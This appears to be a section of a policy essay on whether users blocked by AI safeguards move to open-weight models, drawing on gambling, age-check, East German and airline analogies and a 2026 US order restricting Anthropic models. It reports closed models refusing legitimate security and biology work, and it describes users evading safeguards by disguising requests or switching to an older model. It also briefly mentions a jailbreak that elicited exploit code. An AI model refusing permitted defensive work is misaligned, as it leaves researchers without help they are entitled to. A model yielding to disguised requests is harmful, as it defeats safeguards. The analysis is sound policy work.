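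H2 Gambling Capital, a commercial data company, estimated channelisation by money at 87% for 2024, then lowered this to 77% and forecast 75% for 2025. These figures are much higher than the regulator's 53%. Most of the disagreement could come from the ratio chosen for illegal sites' revenue per search relative to licensed sites'. Licensed sites took €602 million in late 2025, so the regulator's figure implies about €534 million for illegal sites. If illegal sites earned the same per search as licensed ones, their revenue would be about €191 million and channelisation would be 76%.

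Search figures can also be manipulated. Before the regulator removed the three suspect operators, its method showed the illegal market quadrupling within a few months and then halving. The formula can go out of date when the rules change. After October 2024, licensed sites earned 25% less per search because the same level of player interest now led to smaller losses.

### Did the heaviest gamblers leave first?

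In late 2025, about 480,000 people a month gambled only on licensed sites, 20,000 used both licensed and illegal sites, and 30,000 used only illegal ones. About a tenth of players used illegal sites, but those sites took nearly half of the estimated losses. That is roughly €1,800 a month per user of an illegal site, compared with €200 per user of a licensed one. Without the 2.8 ratio, the illegal-site figure would still be about €640.

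People who lose heavily are therefore probably much more common on illegal sites, as the regulator also infers. However, the player counts come from a panel with only about 300 online gamblers, so the illegal group may be about 30 people. If the panel missed many users of illegal sites, their average losses would be lower than these figures suggest.

Showing that the limits drove heavy gamblers away is harder. Some may have used illegal sites before October 2024. Others may have signed up to Cruks, the national register that bars people from licensed gambling at their own request. It listed 111,534 people in January 2026, and any who wanted to gamble online before their exclusion ended would have had to use an illegal site. The regulator could check whether accounts that hit the limit became inactive soon afterwards, but its data do not show whether their owners then gambled elsewhere. The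 evidence fits Hirschman's expectation that those who lose most from a decline leave first, but does not prove it.

### What seems to govern displacement

People who switched sites mostly went to ones they could easily find. Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 adult sites and found that nearly all the time users shifted went to XVideos and XNXX, the two biggest sites that ignored the laws. They detected no shift to obscure sites. The leading open-weight models are also easy to find, because the press covers each launch and OpenRouter lists them beside the closed models.

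When evasion took little effort, many users preferred it to switching. Americans spent about three hours on restricted sites through VPNs for every hour they shifted to other sites, and some Dutch gamblers opened extra accounts. The scientists who disguised their research to keep using Claude did something similar. An AI provider that counts only cancelled accounts would miss users who stay and get round the safeguards.

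Enforcement against suppliers that ignore the law also matters. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pornhub complied because it was the best-known site and had already faced a scandal, while XVideos and XNXX relied on the difficulty of enforcing state laws abroad. They note that checking ages on the device could make VPNs less useful, but would not stop people from moving to sites that ignore the rules. In the Netherlands, large foreign gambling operators withdrew when licensing began in October 2021, and estimated illegal revenue fell from about €110 million a month to €55 million. The earlier figure is probably too high, and gamblers had also gained a legal alternative, so enforcement may not explain the whole drop.

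Finally, a rule may place most of its burden on a few heavy users. An age check applies equally to every visitor, but the Dutch limits barely affected most players and severely restricted the accounts that had produced most of the revenue. The number of players on licensed sites therefore stayed fairly steady while those sites' share of the money fell. An AI provider's number of users could likewise hold steady while many security researchers or biologists move their work elsewhere.

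### Where downloadable models differ

An unlicensed casino can offer the same roulette game as a licensed one, and a heavy gambler may prefer it because it has no limit. Money bet there therefore does at least as much harm. A misuser who moves to an open-weight model, by contrast, usually gets a less capable model, so the number of people who move can overstate how much harm moves with them, especially for tasks that need the newest models.

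An illegal casino can take players' money only while it is operating. The Dutch regulator found that searches for a gambling brand fall almost to zero soon after it closes, so shutting down an illegal casino probably ends its business quickly. Nobody can shut down models that people have already downloaded, so a shift of users to these models may be harder to reverse.

The most important difference between gambling and AI misuse is who gets hurt. Gambling can ruin families, but the player bears much of the loss, and no single player accounts for most of the harm in the country. One person who uses an AI model in a serious attack could hurt thousands of others. Suppose 3 of 100 misusers move to an open-weight model and can do as much damage with it as before. If those three would have caused as much harm as the other 97 together, the displacement rate is 3% by headcount but 50% by harm.

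## How far does exit limit governments that regulate AI?

A government can order a closed provider to stop serving someone, but that person can still run a model they have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and within days a Chinese company released a strong open-weight model.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users'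 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave a reason but few details. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed a jailbreak had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

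Anthropic later found that eight other models could all produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the displacement rate for this task could have been close to 100%, because anyone could have done the same with a downloaded model. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and its test covered only what Amazon had reported. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given access to much stronger abilities, although nobody had found one.

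On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, so the order left the model stricter than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

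The Commerce Department's order also rested on uncertain law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never treated remote access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting people abroad use software over the internet was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order a week before Commerce lifted it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

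### Did users move to GLM-5.2?

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). The company used the coincidence in its advertising. GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) reports that Z.ai set the opening for 17:21, the time of day at which Anthropic had received Lutnick's letter, and that its announcement mentioned cutting-edge models that "suddenly become unavailable". A model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained in the day between the order and its release, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising.

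*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, collected daily traffic data from OpenRouter and concluded that GLM took Anthropic's market share. The table converts the post's percentages into weekly totals and combines the traffic of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2.

| Week in June | All models (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | Anthropic's share | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8, before Fable 5 | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% | 0.4 |
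| 9 to 15, launch and order | 29 | 6.0 | 20.7% | 0.4 |
| 16 to 22, GLM-5.2's weights published | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% | about 2.5 |
| 23 to 29 | 32 | 5.6 | 17.6% | 2.3 |

Anthropic's share fell after the order, but it still handled more traffic at the end of June than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Between the launch week and the end of June, Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, while GLM's rose by about 1.9 trillion. Even if all the traffic Anthropic lost went to GLM, it would explain only a sixth of GLM's growth. A less cautious estimate, which assumes that Anthropic would have kept its launch-week share of a growing market, puts the loss at about 1 trillion tokens a week, enough to explain half of GLM's growth. That baseline is high, though, because developers were trying out Fable 5 during the launch week.

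Users did not immediately rush to GLM either. GLM-5.1, the older model already on OpenRouter, had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day, but it handled only 36 to 50 billion a day in the three days after the order. Two of those days were a weekend, but traffic was still below normal on the Monday. It jumped on the Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the open release of GLM-5.2. The new model seems to have drawn users to GLM more than the loss of Fable 5 did.

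American companies had also started using Chinese models well before June. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models had received more than 30% of those companies' tokens on OpenRouter in every week since 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst pointed to prices 60% to 90% below those of the leading American models. GLM-5.2 spread unusually fast. On Vercel, another developer platform, its customer count grew about 80-fold in its first full week, although almost any successful launch produces a large multiple because it starts from so few users. The change was smaller among all companies that paid for AI. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that 6.1% of them paid for a platform offering open-weight and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

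None of these figures tracks individual customers. OpenRouter could check which models the accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June turned to after it became unavailable. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that use of GLM-5.2 rose, but not that the order caused customers to switch to it.

The order may still drive customers away over time, because it gave companies a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve. A model held in reserve would hardly show up in June's traffic.

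### The regulator's choice

When users can switch to a model that a rule doesn't cover, a government can accept that some will leave, loosen the rule, or extend it to the other model. A closed provider can do only the first two. A government also doesn't lose subscriptions when users leave, so exit limits it mainly by shifting harm to models outside the rule and by making domestic companies less competitive.

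Accepting displacement makes sense while the rule still prevents a good deal of harm. In the earlier invented example, the strict policy prevented 190 successful attacks even after 40% of the misusers had left, and loosening it would let those attacks succeed. Loosening makes more sense for tasks that any model can do, like the one in Amazon's report.

Extending the rule can prevent at most the harm that displacement now causes, which is 60 successes in the example. A measure that stopped a quarter of the people who had left would prevent 15, if they went back to the strict closed model. The value of an extension therefore depends on how many misusers it reaches. A government could impose it at several points.

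### Release

A government can make developers test a model, or get permission, before they publish its weights. Once the weights are published, the government can no longer stop every copy at once.

The European Union's AI Act regulates models at this stage. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether the weights are open or closed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover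 or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

The Act applies to foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, but a fine may be hard to collect from a Chinese company with no European business. A withdrawal order also does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. The threshold may also miss some strong models. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a model of that design would cross the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the risk first.

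The United States has no comparable law. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the administration was still working out safety standards for American models. A licensing requirement for publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing scheme include speech protections regardless.

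China's government has the most power over new releases because Chinese companies develop the leading open-weight models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. But Chinese companies have used open releases to win acceptance abroad. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" for people to use the company's models. Despite the restrictions reportedly under consideration in July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

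If Beijing did stop new releases, people could keep using the models they had downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind. Users who wanted newer models would have to get them from developers in other countries. The best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so a Chinese export ban would make leaving less attractive at first, but still possible.

### Hosting

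Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a host to run it, so a government could regulate hosts instead of developers. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A milder rule might make hosts keep logs, check customers' identities or run a safety classifier. This could affect people who misuse models as well as businesses. It would work best for the biggest models, since few criminals own enough data-centre chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

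Some users would get past a hosting rule. A host in another country could offer the same model, much as XVideos stayed open to Americans when Pornhub closed. Users could also rent chips in a data centre and load the weights privately, and its owner might not know which model was running. GLM-5.2 compressed to four bits per parameter would barely fit on three such chips, and smaller models run on a home computer. As small models improve, a hosting rule covers less of the misuse it was meant to prevent.

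### Business use and public procurement

Most companies would obey a ban on Chinese models, because they have auditors, lawyers and contracts. The US government threatened a similar measure in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions and additions to the Entity List were "on the table".

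The Entity List would be poorly suited to this purpose because it restricts what companies may supply to a listed firm, and a company that downloads free weights supplies nothing. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and many American companies adopted the model anyway. Financial sanctions could forbid dealings with a developer, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the law authorizing them bars controls on "informational materials". A court might decide that weights qualify as such materials. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) suggests that the government could also pressure companies to avoid Chinese models without formally banning them.

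Governments have the clearest authority over what they buy themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were before Congress in October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on those models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese companies out of the Defense Department, along with derivatives such as models fine-tuned, compressed or merged from the restricted ones.

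A supplier to the government might drop Chinese models from all its products instead of maintaining two versions, so these rules could change behaviour well beyond government offices. The rule on derivatives would be hard to enforce, because a start-up can fine-tune GLM-5.2, give it an American name and not disclose its origin. Investigators could compare the two sets of weights if they had both, but a different model trained on GLM-5.2's answers would be much harder to trace.

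Neither kind of rule does much about misuse, because criminals such as ransomware gangs do not bid for federal contracts or follow corporate compliance policies. By mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models from commercial use or added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over the distillation allegations.

### Chips

Chip restrictions cannot affect models that people have already downloaded, but they can delay new ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide such chips to data centres that offer "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Because advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil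 and Thailand could end up in China, the rule also requires licences for those sales, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

Chinese developers seem to have felt the effect quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's major models could grow from six months to a year or more. A longer wait widens the average capability gap, because the gap keeps growing until the next release. If a new Moonshot model starts two months behind and the next comes six months later, the gap grows from two months to eight and averages five. If the next comes a year later, the gap grows to 14 months and averages eight. The real change could be smaller, because other developers release models in between, or larger, because a developer with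 fewer chips may also start further behind.

This would lower the displacement rate for users everywhere, including misusers who ignore every other rule. But China can partly replace the chips with its own. Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* in Tom's Hardware. Just Security, a site on national security law, argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to decide who leads once open weights and fine-tuning have spread the technology worldwide.

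Distillation lets developers get more out of the chips they have, so American companies have also tried to stop it. Zhou reports that Anthropic's new defences cut extractable reasoning by 90% to 99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic asked other providers to adopt similar defences because distillers would otherwise move to less protected services. Governments face the same problem with people who misuse AI.

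### Export controls on models

An order like the one in June would do little about GLM-5.2, even if Z.ai obeyed it, because other hosts would still have the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

American export regulations also do not apply to software that has been widely disseminated, as *Harvard Law Review* explains. A rule controlling exports of the weights of advanced closed models exempted published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Extending export controls to open weights would come close to banning their publication, because developers would have to check who was downloading them. Just Security argues that such controls would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse inside the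 United States.

If the government applied such controls only to American developers, people could still use Chinese models. The June order created a similar imbalance by making the newest American models unavailable without restricting Chinese ones.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, amid rumours of a ban, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Amazon signed it, OpenAI joined later, and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its main arguments. The signatories say that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights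 let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Finally, they ask policymakers not to confuse distillation, which they call a widely used technique, with theft.

The June order supports the argument about single points of failure, since one letter ended everybody's access to Fable 5. The claim about safeguards is weaker. Researchers can study an open-weight model more thoroughly, but any safeguard they develop protects only the copies whose owners choose to use it. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers.

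Anthropic did not sign. In a reply three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and rejected a ban on business use because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He worried most that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. Barring American companies from using that government's published models would not prevent this, because it could train the more powerful ones in secret.

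Amodei asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to deliver even in the best case. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions for each model before release.

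Amodei acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Amodei thought this was possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. The proposal is weakest if China refuses, because the tests would then not cover the developers of the best open-weight models.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". According to Axios, Sacks and other critics fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape safety rules so that smaller or newer rivals struggle to meet them. Uren repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed source close to the administration said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models. If Anthropic was one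 of those labs, the claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, but the source named no company.

The closed labs would certainly gain from some restrictions. A ban on business use would send paying customers back to them while hardly affecting criminals, as one would expect from regulatory capture. Anthropic opposes that ban, but it supports chip controls and action against distillation, which would also slow its cheapest competitors. Opposing the ban therefore does not prove that Anthropic is disinterested. Mandatory tests would burden Anthropic too, though a large company can pay for them more easily than a small one. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would reduce that advantage.

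OpenAI and Anthropic do not always want the same rules. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that included independent tests every six months and lawsuits by the state's attorney general, while OpenAI endorsed a version without either. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to ask for stricter supervision of itself, unless it expected to bear the cost of compliance more easily than they could.

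A rule can enrich a company and still prevent harm, so the company's motives for supporting it do not show whether it is a good idea. The capture argument is a better reason to ask for evidence that a rule affects people who misuse AI than to reject every rule the closed labs support.

Sacks also made an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. He saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", and cited a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs that closed models refused to work on. That is one developer's account, but it resembles Hugging Face's experience. The argument is strong, but it applies only to tasks that open-weight models already do well.

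### Whom can the rules reach?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on open-weight models can work. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, thinks that governments can control how businesses use these models. They could both be right, because most businesses obey the law, unlike most people who misuse the models.

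The case for closing the exit depends on whether this prevents more harm than it causes by reducing competition, research and pressure on closed providers. In the invented example, a ban on business use that stops only 2% of the misusers who had moved to an open-weight model prevents about one successful attack. If the ban also stops defenders from using GLM-5.2 when a closed model refuses to help, and two attacks succeed as a result, it does more harm than good, even without counting higher prices. A hosting rule that stopped half of those misusers would prevent 30 successful attacks, and might be justified if defenders could easily prove their identity to hosts.

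Some of the losses are harder to measure in the same units. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. Customers would also lose a cheap alternative, and closed providers would have less reason to keep their prices low and their filters precise.

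How far exit limits governments may differ between fields. In cybersecurity, open-weight models already help both attackers and defenders, so a restriction that only defenders obey could easily backfire. In biology, a single successful attack could kill far more people than any cyberattack, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to make one possible. That is a much stronger reason to restrict models before release, but only those that could provide such help. Mandatory testing before release would let governments restrict those models and leave the rest available. But if only American and European developers had to test, Amazon's Ergo would face a delay that Kimi K3.1 Pro did not, and users in a hurry would have another reason to choose Kimi, even though its developer had not been required to test it.

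## Does the option to leave weaken complaints or strengthen them?

A rule that stopped people from switching to open-weight models could either strengthen or weaken their complaints to closed providers. Hirschman described two opposite effects in his 1970 book. When leaving is easy, fewer people bother to complain, and those who leave are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. But managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it can leave.

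### The railway and the school

Hirschman started from a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway, which was losing freight to lorries. It was even losing peanuts, which had to travel about 800 miles from the north to the ports, a distance at which trains should have had the advantage. The railway stayed bad, although economists would expect competition to force it to improve. The government covered its losses, so managers could ignore the lost revenue. The customers who cared most about the service had already switched to lorries and no longer pressed for reform. Without the lorries, they would have had to keep pressing for a better railway.

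The declining school in the same book loses its critics in a similar way. The parents who move their children to private schools are often the ones who would have written to the head teacher, joined the school board and checked whether anything changed. After they leave, the school faces much less pressure to improve, even though most of its pupils remain.

A closed AI provider could lose its best critics to open-weight models. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 customers object to a biology filter, and 60 of them cancel. In the next customer survey, 40 of the remaining 940 object, about 4% instead of 10%. The filter is the same, but it now looks like a smaller problem. The 60 who left probably include people who could have shown the engineers which harmless requests the filter blocked, because the technical skill that helps customers switch also helps them diagnose faults.

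Some managers may be glad to see such people go. Hirschman described a "lazy monopolist" that faces fewer complaints because its most demanding customers can go elsewhere. Managers at an AI company might feel the same about security researchers who post every refusal online, particularly if those researchers bring in little money. The railway is an extreme case, though, because the state covered the revenue it lost when customers left, while most AI companies would notice the loss.

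### When does complaining pay?

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, uses game theory to show how Hirschman's two effects fit together. In the model, a leader sets a policy for members who can leave. The leader can stand for a closed provider, and the members for users whom a safeguard blocks. The two sides divide 100 points, and a looser safeguard gives the users more of them. If the users leave, they get u points from the alternative and the provider keeps p. Since u + p is less than 100, both sides can do better if the users stay.

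Users who don't organise get a take-it-or-leave-it offer of u, just enough to keep them. Users who organise pay a cost of w points, but can then bargain. They and the provider split equally what they gain by staying together, which is 100 − u − p. The users therefore get:

u + (100 − u − p) / 2

Organising is worthwhile only if w is less than (100 − u − p) / 2. All the figures in this table are invented, including the value of 20 for w.

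| Situation | u | p | Do users organise? | What the policy gives them | After the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alternative | 20 | 20 | Yes | 50 | 30 |
| Better alternative | 38 | 20 | Yes | 59 | 39 |
| Slightly better still | 42 | 20 | No | 42 | 42 |
| Poor alternative, and the provider hardly minds losing them | 20 | 50 | No | 20 | 20 |

As the alternative improves from 20 to 38, complaining wins users a better policy because their bargaining position is stronger. At 42, there is too little left to bargain over, so the users stop organising and the policy gets 17 points worse for them. They still come out 3 points ahead, because they save the 20 points that organising takes. In practice, however, many users benefit from other people's complaints without complaining themselves, and they would lose the 17 points and save nothing.

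The last row describes users the provider can lose without much harm. They have little to gain from bargaining, so they keep quiet and get a bad deal. Gehlbach cites Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with long pay delays. Many of them worked for dominant local employers that had little to fear from their leaving.

Hirschman thought loyalty would encourage people to complain instead of leaving. Gehlbach agrees that it can, but distinguishes loyalty that makes leaving painful from loyalty that makes complaining easier. The users in the third row could get 42 elsewhere. If attachment to the provider lowers the value of leaving by 10 points, they organise and win 56, but keep only 36 after the cost of organising. The provider in effect profits from their attachment. If loyalty instead makes them feel responsible for improving the service, and so halves the cost of organising, they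 win 61 and keep 51.

In this model, the leader always gains by making it harder to complain. Making it harder to leave is riskier because, although the leader can then offer members less, members have more reason to organise. A provider that wanted to keep a strict policy with little resistance might therefore make it easy for users to export their data but leave their complaint forms unanswered.

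Gehlbach assumes that all members are alike and that everyone knows what the others want. Under those assumptions, the leader always offers enough to keep people, so nobody leaves. The model therefore can't reproduce the case of the Nigerian railway, where some customers cared much more than others and left first. It also doesn't include people learning something from seeing others leave.

### East Germany in 1989

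For about forty years, East Germany seemed to confirm that being able to leave weakens protest. East Germans who reached West Germany automatically became citizens there and kept their language and culture, so leaving was more attractive to them than to Poles or Hungarians. Even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people a year moved west, many of them without permission. The government encouraged some of its loudest opponents to go. Open opposition was rare after the authorities crushed an uprising in 1953, though fear and the lack of an independent institution like Poland's Catholic Church also help explain that.

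After Hungary opened its border with the West in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left that way, while demonstrations at home grew. More than 300,000 people marched in Leipzig on 6 November, three days before the Wall fell. Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory and concluded that flight and protest had together brought down the regime, although people had previously experienced them mainly as alternatives.

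One explanation is that the departures from East Germany gave people information. Gehlbach quotes Hirschman's view that the government's failure to stop the flight signalled a serious decline in its authority, which would have made protest look less dangerous. Discontented people could also see how many others felt as they did, which is hard to find out in a dictatorship. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, adds that mass exit gave protesters a focal point, an event they could all respond to without being coordinated. But exit may explain only part of the protest, because protest was already becoming safer after the Soviet Union did not intervene when Poland and Hungary began to reform.

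In 2003 Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim used county- or municipal-level data to test whether emigration first increases protest and then reduces it. According to Gehlbach, higher emigration went with more protest where emigration was low, but with less protest where it was high.

Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented residents, each with a 5% chance of protesting, so about 50 do. If 200 leave and this emboldens the rest, raising each person's chance to 25%, about 200 protest. If 900 leave, at most 100 can protest. The real data are correlations between places, so they can't prove that the departures caused the protests. A particularly harsh local administration, for instance, could have caused both.

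More protest doesn't always bring more change, either. Gehlbach cites political scientist Leonard Schoppa's work on Japan, which argued that reform is most likely when few people leave, because complaints are then strong, or when a great many leave, because the departures themselves do damage. When a moderate number leave, the people in charge can ignore both the departures and the complaints. If the same is true of AI providers, a steady trickle of users leaving for open-weight models could be the worst outcome for those who stay.

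Departures probably carry less information among AI users than they did in East Germany. Complaining about a chatbot was never dangerous, so other people's departures can't make it safer. A biologist's download of DeepSeek is also private, whereas the exodus from East Germany was widely known. The exceptions are users who leave publicly. When Hugging Face and Andrew Ng described which models had refused their security work and which had completed it, other defenders learned that the refusals they had met were not unusual and that an alternative worked.

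### Complaints to airlines

Companies rarely publish the complaints they receive, so researchers had little systematic evidence on complaints in ordinary markets until customers began complaining on social media. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) collected about 3.9 million tweets to or about the seven largest US airlines from August 2012 to July 2014, excluding retweets and irrelevant messages. They tested whether passengers complain more when flights run late, and whether the airline's share of the local market matters.

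The researchers couldn't tell which flight a tweet was about, so they matched tweets to cities, mainly by the home town in the user's profile, which they could identify for 36% of tweets. For each airline, city and day, they counted the tweets and the number of flights that were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late, and measured both counts against what was normal for that airline in that city. Then they compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so a snowstorm that delayed every airline could not by itself explain the result.

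An increase of one standard deviation in an airline's delays and cancellations was associated with an increase in tweets of 0.07 standard deviations in cities where the airline ran less than 30% of flights, 0.12 where it ran 30 to 50%, and 0.16 where it ran more than half. These effects are small, and delays explained only about half of one percent of the variation in tweets. But the increase was larger for tweets that mentioned lateness and for very negative tweets, which suggests that passengers were complaining about the service rather than just passing time at the airport.

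Hirschman's first mechanism could explain the pattern, since passengers who can't easily avoid an airline have to complain instead. Gans and colleagues suggest another reason, that a dominant airline charges higher fares and so loses more when a passenger leaves. In their model, customers complain only if they expect a concession worth more than the trouble of complaining, and the firm makes the concession only if it costs less than the future profit from keeping the customer. With very many rivals, that profit shrinks towards zero and no complaint is worth answering. A firm with no rivals can ignore complaints because even angry customers will return. Complaining should work best between these extremes, where a firm earns a good profit from customers who could leave.

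The airlines' replies fit this explanation. They publicly answered 21% of the tweets, and were more likely to answer people from cities where the airline ran more than 30% of the flights and people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. Apart from the top 1%, users with more followers were not consistently more likely to get an answer. So the airlines seem to have cared more about keeping valuable customers than about bad publicity. However, Gans and colleagues inferred how easily passengers could leave from the airline's share of flights. They never observed passengers leaving, so the study can't show that answering a complaint kept anyone from switching.

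For AI providers, the airline study suggests that open-weight models could weaken complaints in a second way, by pushing down profits. Suppose a closed provider makes $100 a month in profit from a laboratory and expects to keep it as a customer for a year. Fixing a fault that would otherwise drive the laboratory away is worth up to $1,200. If competition cuts the monthly profit to $20, the same fix is worth at most $240.

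But unlike an airline voucher, which helps one passenger, a better classifier helps everyone the old one blocked. If retraining the classifier costs $10,000, it pays for itself by keeping nine laboratories at the higher profit per laboratory, or 42 at the lower one. AI users may therefore gain more by complaining together about the same fault than by threatening to leave one by one.

### Being heard without having a say

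In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguish affective voice, which expresses feelings and tries to persuade, from effective voice, which has a binding result through a transparent process, as a vote does. A customer who tweets a complaint at an airline has only affective voice, because even if the airline replies, it alone decides what to do. Frey and Schneider argue that online communities offer plenty of affective voice but little effective voice. Members can post, sign petitions and press "like", but they usually can't vote out a moderator.

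Easy exit can hide how little power users have over the rules. A person can leave a Facebook group with one click and still be on Facebook, and the company may even learn something useful for advertising from the departure. Muting someone changes what one user sees but not the rules. AI users can also escape a safeguard without leaving the provider. When Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about sequencing, two biologists could get an answer from the older Opus 5. Anthropic kept their business and didn't change the newer model's filter.

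Users can influence a company without a binding vote. In 2015 a revolt by Reddit's moderators brought down the company's chief executive. Facebook's 2009 user vote on a change to its policies failed to bind the company because only about 600,000 people took part, and the threshold was 30% of active users, or about 60 million. Frey and Schneider say users may not have known about the vote, may have found the terms of service too obscure, or may have disliked both choices.

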